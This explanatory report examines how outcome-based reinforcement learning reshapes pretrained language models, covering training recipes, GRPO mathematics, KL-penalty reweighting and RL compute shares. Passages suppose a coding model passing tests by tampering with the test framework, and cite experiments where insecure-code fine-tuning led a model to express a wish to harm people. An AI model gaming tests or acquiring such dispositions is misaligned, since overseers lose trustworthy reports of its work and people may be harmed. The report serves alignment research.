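# How Strongly Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning Reshapes What Language Models Learned in Pretraining

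## How frontier models are trained and what the question asks

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers first train it to predict existing text, such as web pages, code, books and scientific papers. Later they use reinforcement learning, in which they let the model attempt tasks, score each attempt (often only on whether it succeeded) and adjust the network to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers disagree about how deeply reinforcement learning changes what a model tends to do. Some think it mostly selects among behaviors and characters the model had already learned from text, while others think enough training on results can turn a model into something the text alone would never have suggested.

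### From text prediction to reinforcement learning

Pretraining supplies most of a model's knowledge and produces what is called a base model. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes one current pipeline in unusual detail. Its largest model has 375 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out that predicting text well takes some grasp of multiplication when the text is a worked solution to 347 × 28, and a model of the speaker's goals, traits and way of talking when it is a speech or a forum argument. They call such simulated characters personas, and a base model can produce a great many of them.

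Mid-training still trains the model to predict the next token, but on more carefully selected data. For K2 this meant about 1.9 trillion more tokens, including long documents and agent trajectories, which are records of a model working through a task by calling tools and reading the results. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) write in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* that frontier models now go through this stage, and publish NVIDIA's recipe for it. About two fifths of their data mixture is merged pull requests (accepted changes to a code project) with the surrounding discussion. Whole code repositories make up a fifth, repeated pretraining data another fifth, and agent trajectories a tenth.

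The trajectories, a tenth of the mixture, account for most of its gain on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. After 100 billion tokens of mid-training and the same later fine-tuning, the mixture without trajectories raised the score from 59.7% to 60.5%, while the full mixture raised it to 63.5%. Reinforcement learning therefore starts with a model that has already seen many examples of agents at work.

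In the standard order, supervised fine-tuning comes next. Developers collect demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses, and train the model to reproduce the responses. Reinforcement learning follows, and both stages are part of "post-training". The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists its stages in this order, with a round of preference tuning (training on pairs of better and worse answers) in between. Other teams use a different order. The K2 team trained five separate reinforcement-learning experts from the mid-trained model, in areas such as search and scientific reasoning, merged their weights into one model, and ran supervised fine-tuning last to fill the remaining gaps.

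The best-known staged recipe is by now a historical one. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, dates the reinforcement-learning era of post-training from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek first applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, with rewards only for correct answers and a fixed output format. The result, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics contest for school students, but its reasoning was difficult to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1 itself the company ran four steps:

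1. supervised fine-tuning on some thousands of conversational demonstrations of reasoning;
2. reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks;
3. more supervised fine-tuning, on good samples from the model together with writing and other general material;
4. a final round of reinforcement learning that combined correctness with scores for helpfulness and safety.

Later recipes add more rounds of training. According to Lambert, GLM-5, a Chinese model from February 2026, went through supervised fine-tuning and then three successive rounds of reinforcement learning, one each for reasoning, agent tasks and general behavior.

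All of this makes it harder to define the model that reinforcement learning starts from. In December 2026 Lambert called it unclear whether a "true base model", one with minimal ability to reason step by step, still exists, either publicly or inside the labs. Singh, who leads pretraining at Arcee AI, argues in *The Base Model is Dead* (2026) that examples in the style of supervised fine-tuning have been moving into pretraining. Microsoft comes closest to a counterexample. Its engineers avoided machine-written text in pretraining as far as they could, and the Microsoft AI Team's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning began from a checkpoint with no prior exposure to reasoning traces. But the team soon fine-tuned newer mid-trained checkpoints on transcripts from its reinforcement-learning runs and continued from there. Some of what a 2026 model has learned by imitating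 text therefore comes from text that earlier reinforcement learning shaped, which makes it hard to credit such behavior to a single stage.

### One coding task, step by step

*MAI-Thinking-1* gives enough detail to follow a single problem through a training step. The engineers start from a real pull request that fixed a bug in a public code project. They restore the project to its state before the fix, package it with everything it needs to run, and write a description of the problem. They then run the pull request's tests with and without the human fix. A solution must pass the tests that failed without the fix and passed with it, while the tests that passed both times check that it breaks nothing else. The model sees neither the new tests nor the project's later history, which contains the real solution and would let the model look it up.

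Now the model makes an attempt, known as a rollout. It reasons, runs commands, reads and edits files, and looks at the output until it stops calling tools or hits a limit. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) shows Microsoft's figures from one day of a production run, in which the median software-engineering rollout lasted 93 minutes and took 249 turns.

The method works by comparing attempts, or rollouts, at the same problem, so it needs more than one. If nearly all of them pass or nearly all fail, there is little to compare. The system therefore samples 16 rollouts first and discards the problem if fewer than 5% or more than 80% succeed. Otherwise it continues to 128 rollouts and keeps the problem only if between 10% and 80% succeed.

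Suppose that 32 of the 128 rollouts pass, and that a pass earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0. (The real reward also includes small adjustments for length and language.) The algorithm gives each rollout an "advantage", which is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

The mean here is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update changes the network's weights to make the tokens in passing rollouts more probable in their contexts and the tokens in failing rollouts less probable, in proportion to the advantage. The algorithm limits the credit given for large changes in probability, which keeps the step small. If only 13 of the 128 rollouts had passed, each success would have had an advantage of about +3, so a success affects the update more when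 successes are rare. The system repeats this process on other problems over thousands of steps.

Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the tests pass at the end, the edit that fixed the bug, a pointless detour and a sloppy shortcut are all reinforced equally, so habits that merely accompany success can be reinforced too. When every rollout in a group is equally correct, dividing by the standard deviation also hugely magnifies small differences in behavior, which is why the Cursor Research Team leaves out that step for the coding model described in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

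The other feature is that training can only reinforce what the model produces. If an approach has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each attempt, it would appear in about one of every 7,800 groups of 128 attempts. But these probabilities change during training, and an approach that was very rare at the start may be fairly common after a thousand updates.

### Prior, selection and disposition

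The pretraining prior is the set of probabilities that a model gives to different behaviors and characters before reinforcement learning starts. Despite the name, it includes the effects of mid-training and early fine-tuning. In the coding example, it determines how many of the first 128 rollouts pass and whether they do so through careful debugging, guesswork, or tampering with the test framework. Outcome selection is the pressure that training exerts by making behavior more likely when it achieves a rewarded result.

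Pretraining and reinforcement learning may together produce a capability or a propensity. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) adds a formal difference. More capability never lowers the chance of success at a task, whereas a propensity can be too strong as well as too weak. For example, a system that can do the arithmetic may still choose badly among a certain $10, an even chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500 because it is too risk-averse or too risk-seeking.

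An experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* shows that reinforcement learning can change a model's disposition with little effect on its ability. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model with and without a small extra reward for the share of words in its reasoning that belonged to the target language. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without this reward, but its language stayed consistent with it. Mathematics scores were about the same either way, and coding scores were slightly lower with the reward.

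### The question, and five meanings of "strong"

A model trained with reinforcement learning may have a disposition to check its own work, or to game a test when the honest solution is hard. For each such disposition, the question is whether the model was already reasonably likely to behave that way just before reinforcement learning, so that reward only changed how often it did so, or whether reward built up a behavior to which the earlier model gave almost no probability. Researchers call the first case reweighting, or elicitation. There is no reason to expect the same answer for every disposition, even within one model.

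People often put the question as whether selection is "strong", and that word covers at least five different quantities.

1. Compute spent: how much machine time goes into reinforcement learning, usually relative to pretraining.
2. Information supplied: how much the rewards specify about what to do. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, however long the rollout.
3. Distance moved: how different the model's outputs are afterwards. The usual measure is KL divergence, which gives the distance that one probability distribution has moved from another.
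4. Abilities added: whether the trained model solves problems that the earlier model could not solve in any reasonable number of attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.
5. Character changed: whether the model's dispositions shift across situations, including those that training never touched.

A model can score high on one of these measures and low on another. Microsoft's median software-engineering rollout takes an hour and a half of machine work, and the tests return a single bit of feedback. By contrast, R1's reinforcement learning used only about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, according to Lambert's figures, yet the same methods had raised R1-Zero's contest score fivefold. The higher score does not show whether the model gained a new ability. DeepSeek attributes part of the success to the base model, which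 had seen plenty of reasoning in its training text and could already generate plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from.

R1's last training stage shows another split. It moved the AIME score only from 78.1% to 79.8%, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where another model judges the quality of chat answers, jumped from 62.1% to 87.6%. The way the model answered changed far more than its mathematics did. (The split is not perfectly clean, since the model's rating on competitive programming problems also rose, from 1746 to 2029.)

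Character is the hardest of the five to infer from the others. Marks and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code in response to simple requests. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then expressed a desire to harm people. Training on the same code did not cause this broad change when the prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they are not evidence that outcome rewards have the same effect. They do show that a change of character can't be inferred from the amount of training or from the narrow skill it taught.

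These distinctions matter because some arguments about AI risk depend on them. According to these arguments, training hard enough for results makes a model steer toward outcomes in dangerous ways, whatever it is like inside. This requires selection strong enough to override the prior. If post-training instead mostly selects and refines a character the model learned from text, then making a system safe depends largely on getting that character right, though Marks and colleagues leave open whether the character is the only source of goal-directed behavior in current assistants. The senses of strength most directly relevant to the risk arguments are how much training changes the model's character and, to a lesser extent, how much it adds to the model's abilities. Heavy use of compute is at best indirect evidence of either.

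## How reward reweights behavior: the mathematics and its limits

One common training objective is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Its exact solution multiplies the starting model's probability of each output by a factor that depends only on the reward. Real training can change the model less than this solution would, because a behavior has to occur before it can be rewarded. It can also change the model much more.

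### The optimum of reward minus a KL penalty

Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the starting model gives to an output $x$, $\pi(x)$ the probability after training, and $r(x)$ the reward. The objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of the trained model from the starting model. The larger the constant β, the more extra reward it takes to justify a given divergence.

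To find the maximum, define a candidate distribution

$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for $\pi_0$ and substituting into the objective cancels the reward terms and leaves

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best new probability is therefore proportional to the old probability times exp(reward/β).

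In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule. They introduce a yes-or-no variable for whether the model is optimal, and let exp(r(x)) be the probability of "yes" given output $x$ (with rewards shifted so that none is positive). Conditioning on "yes" multiplies the old probability of $x$ by exp(r(x)) and rescales the result. The starting model is the prior, the reward is the evidence, and β controls how much the evidence counts.

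On this reading, the penalty is essential. If β is zero, the best policy puts all its probability on whichever output scores highest, and the prior has no influence on the optimum except perhaps to break ties. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the penalty, more than the reward maximization, explains why this kind of training works. They acknowledge that the ideal posterior may be a distribution that no setting of the network's weights can produce, and that the Bayesian view does not explain why reward in some preference-training runs rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence.

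The formula multiplies the probabilities of outputs that earn the same reward by the same factor, so their relative frequencies don't change. Suppose a coding model passes the tests honestly fifty times for every time it passes by tampering with them, and both kinds of pass earn the same reward. At the optimum, both are more common, but the ratio is still fifty to one. Under the formula, a pass-or-fail reward therefore changes how often the model succeeds but not the relative frequencies of the ways it succeeds, which come from the prior.

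### Two behaviors, worked through

Consider a model that can behave in only two ways, one of which earns 1 more unit of reward than the other. Dividing the formula for one by the formula for the other removes $Z$:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1-p_{\text{old}}} \times \exp\!\left(\frac{\text{reward gap}}{\beta}\right)$$

Training multiplies the odds of the better-paid behavior by a fixed number. What that does to its probability depends heavily on where it started.

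| Prior probability | β | Odds multiplied by | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 2.7 | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | about 22,000 | 0.996 |
| one in a billion | 0.1 | about 22,000 | 0.00002 |
| one in a billion | 0.04 | about 72 billion | 0.986 |

The rewarded behavior becomes the more likely one when the reward gap divided by β exceeds the log of the prior odds against it:

$$\frac{\text{reward gap}}{\beta} > \ln\frac{1-p_{\text{old}}}{p_{\text{old}}}$$

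The right-hand side is 4.6 for a prior of 0.01 and 20.7 for a prior of one in a billion. A behavior with the second prior is ten million times rarer, but the pressure needed to make it dominant is only 4.5 times as large. Each further tenfold drop in the prior adds 2.3.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports a β of 0.001 for R1-Zero. At that value, the formula implies that a reward gap of 1 would overcome prior odds of about $10^{434}$ to one. If the formula fully described training, the prior would hardly constrain such a run.

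### A behavior has to appear before reward can act on it

The formula uses the reward for every possible output, but training can reinforce only what appears in the rollouts. A behavior with probability $p$ appears on average once every $1/p$ rollouts, and the chance of seeing it at least once in $n$ rollouts is $1-(1-p)^n$.

Each step of R1-Zero's training sampled 16 rollouts for each of 32 questions, so its 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million rollouts. A behavior whose probability stayed at one in a billion per rollout throughout training would have had about a 1 in 190 chance of appearing even once. But with the same β and a reward gap of 1, the formula gives that behavior a probability of nearly 100%.

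*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between answers a model could possibly produce and those that sampling can realistically find. A language model gives every permitted sequence of tokens some positive probability, so strictly nothing is missing from the prior. But many correct answers are so improbable that no realistic number of samples would reveal them. A more useful test is whether the model's chance of success on a question is above or below about $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of attempts that can be made in practice.

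### GRPO, and why equal scores teach nothing

The advantage formula in the earlier coding example comes from group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, an algorithm that DeepSeek presented in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) train a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward to expect. In GRPO the group's average takes the critic's place. For a rollout with advantage $A$, the algorithm maximizes

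$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\rho$ is the probability of the output under the current policy divided by its probability under the slightly older policy that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio above $1+\varepsilon$ for good rollouts or below $1-\varepsilon$ for bad ones. The KL term measures the current policy's distance from a separate reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is usually the model before reinforcement learning.

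Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the result of the worked example a good deal. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that if a fraction $p$ of rollouts succeed, each success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The gap between them is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is never less than 2 and is about 10 at $p = 0.01$. The optimum of each round has the same form as before, with this gap in place of the raw reward gap. With a prior of 0.01 and β = 1, the plain formula gave 0.027, while one round of Mroueh's recursion gives 0.996.

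Mroueh also proves that the success rate settles at a fixed point above its starting value. The analysis omits clipping, allows the policy to be any distribution, and assumes that each round finds its exact optimum, so it describes the direction of change better than its speed. Not every recipe includes the division. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), on a model for science and mathematics problems, describes subtracting the group mean without dividing, much as the Cursor team does.

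The recursion also uses the true success rate, whereas a real group of rollouts gives only an estimate. At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no success. Every rollout in such a group has a reward equal to the group's mean, so every advantage is zero. *ExTra* (2026) states as a lemma that when rewards are equal, the reward part of the objective has zero gradient whatever the network's weights, leaving only the KL penalty, if the recipe has one. Problems that the model never solves or always solves therefore either leave it unchanged or, with a KL penalty, pull it back toward the reference model.

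*Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) gives an idea of how common the unsolved kind is. Out of 2,000 competition problems, the small model Qwen3-1.7B failed to solve 147 in 64 attempts each, and most problems of this kind stayed inert throughout training. ("Unsolvable" is a strong word for this. Zero successes in 64 tries is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4.6%.)

Engineers can handle groups with uniform scores in several ways. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards them and keeps sampling until the batch is full, which saves computation but still provides no training signal from the discarded hard problems. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this biases training toward problems of middling difficulty, and instead gives harder problems more rollouts, which makes a rare success more likely to appear. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons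 from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, recommends partial credit when the reward is stuck at zero, so that failed attempts can receive different scores. Partial credit also changes which behaviors count as successes.

### How much a better algorithm could help

GRPO explores passively: it draws from the current policy and hopes that something good turns up. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, ask whether a better algorithm could avoid depending on the starting model in this way. Their central quantity is the coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the probability of a response under the optimal policy and its probability under the starting model:

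$$C_{\text{cov}} = \max_{x,\,y}\ \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y \mid x)}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response. Informally, $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the number of responses one must sample from the starting model to get a high reward by chance. In the two-behavior example with a prior of 0.01 and β = 0.1, it is about 100, or roughly $1/p$. With a prior of one in a billion and the same β, it is only about 22,000, because even the optimal policy rarely produces the behavior.

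They prove that, in their setting, any algorithm must either look up the reward of a sizeable fraction of all possible responses or draw a number of samples at least proportional to the smaller of $C_{\text{cov}}$ and an exponential in 1/β. Their proof uses a problem with one good response hidden among many. An algorithm can either search blindly through settings of the model's parameters, which takes time exponential in the number of parameters, or keep sampling until it finds the hidden response.

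Good exploration can still greatly reduce the number of responses that need scoring. The same paper gives an algorithm that draws many responses from the starting model but scores only those that differ enough from the ones already scored. The number of rewards it needs doesn't grow with $C_{\text{cov}}$, although the number of samples does. This helps when each reward requires a slow test or a human judgment, but poor coverage still increases the computation needed.

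Two features of the theory limit how far it applies to real models. Its main results cover a simple class of policies, roughly those one gets by training only the last layer of a network, and its lower bound concerns whole responses. Foster and colleagues show that, under a further assumption about the form of the optimal policy, an algorithm can explore one token at a time, and then only token-level coverage matters. For example, if the good response has twenty tokens and the starting model gives each a one-in-ten chance once the earlier tokens are in place, the whole response has a probability of $10^{-20}$, but no single token is hard to find. Ordinary GRPO can't exploit this directly because it scores only finished rollouts.

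### Why training can move a model further than the formula

Many recent recipes weaken the KL penalty or drop it. *DAPO* removes it, arguing that a model learning long reasoning will move far from its initial distribution anyway, so the restriction is unnecessary. Its recipe raised the base model Qwen2.5-32B from near 0% to 50% on AIME 2024. *Aryabhata 2* drops the penalty because two copies of the model, one to train and one for reference, did not fit in the memory of two GPUs.

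DeepSeek kept the penalty for R1-Zero, but every 400 steps it replaced the reference model with the latest policy. The company wanted to balance stability against room to explore over thousands of steps. Each replacement makes the movement so far free of charge, and the penalty starts again from zero. If every stretch of training reached its own optimum, the odds would be multiplied by exp(gap/β) each time. At β = 0.1, a behavior with a prior of one in a billion would go to 0.00002 after the first stretch, 0.33 after the second and 0.9999 after the third. R1-Zero's 10,400 steps contain 26 such stretches. (The calculation still assumes that the behavior appears in the rollouts.)

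*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that even without an explicit KL penalty, early stopping and PPO's limit on each step act as implicit ones, though the exact Bayesian result probably fails for them. *DAPO* gives an example of how clipping limits a step. With the usual ε of 0.2, a token at probability 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 in one round, while clipping places no effective limit on a token at 0.9. Clipping therefore mainly slows the growth of rare choices, so *DAPO* raises ε for the upper limit to 0.28.

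But limiting growth in each round only weakly limits growth over a long run. At 20% growth per round, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 to 0.5 in 22 rounds, and from one in a billion to 0.5 in about 110. R1's first reinforcement-learning stage used an ε of 10, which hardly limits increases.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that in small experiments with models trained from scratch, GRPO without a KL penalty collapsed when reward came only at the end of a task, with errors rising during training. The penalty in these experiments measured distance from the policy that had just generated the rollouts, so it stabilized each update but did not hold the model near a pretrained prior. The result therefore doesn't show that training has to keep a model close to its pretrained prior.

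A second way to go beyond the formula is to reach an unlikely behavior in steps, since each round samples from the updated policy. Suppose a hard problem requires two habits, each of which appears independently in one of every thousand rollouts. Together they appear once in a million. If easier problems reward the first habit by itself, training can make it nearly universal, and then the combination appears once in a thousand. Training can therefore reach the combination in thousands of rollouts instead of about a million.

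Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, develop a theory of this process. They study a one-layer transformer that must carry out a chain of operations and already performs each operation perfectly, so reinforcement learning just has to teach it to chain them. The reward depends only on the final answer. They prove that this training succeeds on short chains, but that beyond a critical length the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small, too small to learn from. Supervised training, which gives feedback on each intermediate step, can teach the model these longer chains.

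Training on a mix of chain lengths changes the outcome. When each difficulty level is only moderately longer than the one before, progress on the easier chains makes the next ones learnable before training stalls. When the gaps are large, performance plateaus for a long time and may then jump suddenly. A model trained to multiply numbers of various lengths showed the same pattern. It improved steadily when the digit counts were closely spaced, but when they were far apart, it went long periods, and sometimes the whole run, without improving on the longer problems.

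Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a behavior that was very unlikely under the prior, if that behavior can develop from simpler ones that earn reward on their own. A behavior that earns reward only when complete is still subject to the $1/p$ limit, however long the run. The theory also assumes that the model already has all the component skills, so it explains how a model learns new combinations of skills better than how it learns new component skills.

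Finally, the formula leaves out generalization. It treats every output as a separate entry in a table, so the reward for one output affects another only through the shared constant $Z$. Neural networks share weights between outputs, so training on one output can change the probability of others more directly. This happens even in the simple policies that Foster and colleagues study, where the adjustment to a response depends on its features. Rewarding one response also makes others with similar features more likely, so a behavior can become common even if training never sampled or rewarded it.

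Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained small language models on human chess games and then applied GRPO to puzzles, rewarding only fully correct solutions. On hard test puzzles, GRPO led the models to favor some correct moves they had almost never played before, but it also strengthened some incorrect moves. None of the test positions had occurred in the training puzzles, so reward cannot have directly reinforced these moves in those positions. The formula predicts neither effect, because how far a reward's influence spreads depends on which situations the network represents as similar.

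## How much training compute now goes to reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1, published in January 2025, took about 5% as much chip time as pretraining. By late 2026, at least two developers appear to have spent more chip time on reinforcement learning than on pretraining. However, chip time overstates how much arithmetic is done in reinforcement learning, and the company-wide shares often quoted don't describe the training of any one model.

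### Three models with published figures

Lambert compares the two stages for three models in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics chip running for one hour.

| Model | Date | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 2.66 million | 0.14 million | about 0.05 |
| Beam | October 2026 | under 4.1 million | about 7.1 million | above 1.7 |
| Inkling 2 Small | November 2026 | about 0.11 million (estimate) | about 0.44 million | about 4 (estimate) |

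The developers used different chips, so the hours are comparable within a row but not between rows.

Beam, from the startup Reflection AI, is the better documented of the two recent cases. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement-learning run that used 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks and produced more than 100 million rollouts. Each rollout therefore took at most about four minutes of chip time on average. Lambert puts pretraining at 6,144 of the same chips for under four weeks, so reinforcement learning used at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining. But Lambert's table has no column for mid-training, and Beam went through two stages of it. Counting those stages as pretraining could lower the ratio.

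Thinking Machines, the developer of Inkling 2 Small, reported how long pretraining took but not how many chips it used, so Lambert assumed about 1,500. The conclusion that reinforcement learning took more chip time is fairly safe even if this guess is well off. Reinforcement learning used 2,048 chips for nine days and pretraining lasted less than three, so pretraining would have needed more than 6,000 chips to match it. The ratio of 4 between reinforcement learning and pretraining is in large part due to how little pretraining the model had. Its reinforcement learning was modest in absolute terms, at about a sixteenth of Beam's GPU-hours.

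GPU-hours also leave out the CPUs that run the environments where agents practice. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that Reflection ran about 1.3 billion sandboxes (isolated environments), including those for evaluations and experiments. The fleet running them peaked at 883,006 virtual CPUs.

As recently as June 2025, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, described the labs' spending on reinforcement learning as generally small next to pretraining. Lambert now thinks that, on balance, reinforcement learning uses more compute than pretraining. Three models are weak evidence of a general trend, though, and Reflection advertises Beam's run as one of the largest by any open lab, so it may well be larger than usual. The ratios also don't show how a developer should divide a fixed budget, which Shen and colleagues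 studied with their chess models.

### Why a company's share is not a model's share

SemiAnalysis has also estimated how Anthropic and OpenAI divide their combined compute. In the chart that Lambert reproduces, pretraining's share falls from 67% in the first quarter of 2024 to 7% in the last quarter of 2026, while the share for post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the later quarters are estimates.

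The chart shows shares of a growing total. If the two companies' combined computing grew about tenfold over the period, 7% at the end would be roughly as much as 67% at the start. The absolute amount of pretraining may therefore have fallen little or not at all.

The shares also include far more than the runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that those final runs made up 9.6% of research and development computing at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. The rest goes to experiments at various scales, synthetic data and unreleased models.

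For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from stock-market filings. They then converted the computation behind each published model into dollars, using assumed chip prices and efficiencies. The results have wide error bars. For example, MiniMax's share drops to 12.2% if its video models are left out. All three estimates also cover 2024 and 2025, before reinforcement learning reached its present scale, but in each, final runs are the smaller part of the total.

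The share of a company's compute that goes to reinforcement learning can be a misleading guide to how its released model was trained. Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute on research and development. The final training runs for one model take 7 units for pretraining and 3 for reinforcement learning. Experiments take the other 90, with 80 for reinforcement learning and 10 for pretraining. Reinforcement learning then accounts for 83% of the company's total but only 30% of the compute used in the released model's final runs.

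Reusing a base model widens the gap further. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on GPT-4o's base model. The company's accounts would include that pretraining once, along with the reinforcement learning for every successor. But each successor is shaped by all of the pretraining and only its own share of the reinforcement learning.

The 55% figure is good evidence of where the labs think progress comes from, but much weaker evidence of how any particular Claude or GPT model was trained. Only figures for single models are direct evidence of how much optimization has acted on one set of weights.

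### GPU-hours and arithmetic operations

Chips typically do less arithmetic per hour in use during reinforcement learning than during pretraining. Pretraining text already exists, so chips can process all the tokens of a document in parallel, whereas the model has to generate a rollout one token at a time. At each step the chip must fetch the model's weights from memory, which often takes longer than the calculation. Generating many rollouts at once helps, but they finish at different times, and an agent may have to wait for a test suite to run before it can continue.

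Alternating between generating and learning adds more idle time. In the simplest arrangement, the system generates a batch of rollouts, waits for the slowest, updates the weights and only then starts the next batch. SemiAnalysis considers this too wasteful to be practical at scale. A technique called PipelineRL sends new weights to the generating chips while rollouts are still in progress, so generation and training can both continue. As a result, one rollout can come from a mixture of older and newer policies. Training still works with some of this mixing, but the model learns worse when rollouts are too stale.

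Estimates of the efficiency gap vary a lot. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on continued training of existing models, gives hardware utilization of 85% for continued pretraining, and 35% and 56% for two stages of reinforcement learning, though the last two figures are very uncertain. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in their main text and 1–10% in their appendix. The two sources probably define utilization differently, since 85% is far outside Denain and Wu's range, but the ratio between stages is still informative.

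Multiplying each GPU-hour ratio by the relative utilization gives a rough ratio of operations. The table uses the midpoints of Denain and Wu's ranges.

| Utilization (reinforcement learning / pretraining) | DeepSeek-R1 | Beam | Inkling 2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| equal | 0.05 | 1.7 | 4 |
| 56% / 85% | 0.03 | 1.1 | 2.6 |
| 12.5% / 25% | 0.03 | 0.85 | 2.0 |
| 35% / 85% | 0.02 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 5.5% / 25% | 0.01 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

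None of these utilization figures comes from the three models, so the table gives only a range of plausible answers. In most rows, Beam's reinforcement learning used fewer operations than its pretraining, even though it took at least 1.7 times as much chip time.

Beam's token counts allow a separate check. By a common approximation, training on a token takes about six operations per active parameter (a parameter the model uses for that token), and generating a token takes about two. Pretraining Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 143 trillion operations per active parameter. Each rollout token takes about eight, two to generate it and six to learn from it. For reinforcement learning to use as much compute as pretraining, 100 million rollouts would have to average nearly 180,000 tokens each.

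Long agent tasks can reach such lengths, but Beam's training also included mathematics and programming contests, and Reflection penalized unnecessary tokens, so the average was probably lower. The approximation ignores the computation for attention, which grows with the length of the text, and including it would raise reinforcement learning's share. Pretraining certainly accounts for most of the arithmetic in R1, and more likely than not in Beam as well, though there the margin may be small.

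### What the compute buys

Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has not seen, and it depends only on the first stage of training. If two models have the same loss but very different abilities, the difference must come mostly from something other than better text prediction.

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026 and proposed loss as a basis for shared limits on the pace of development. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He compared the losses with scores on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The numbers below come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account of Kaplan's article by the Chinese technology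 outlet 机器之心.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies' losses are on different scales, so they are comparable only within a company.

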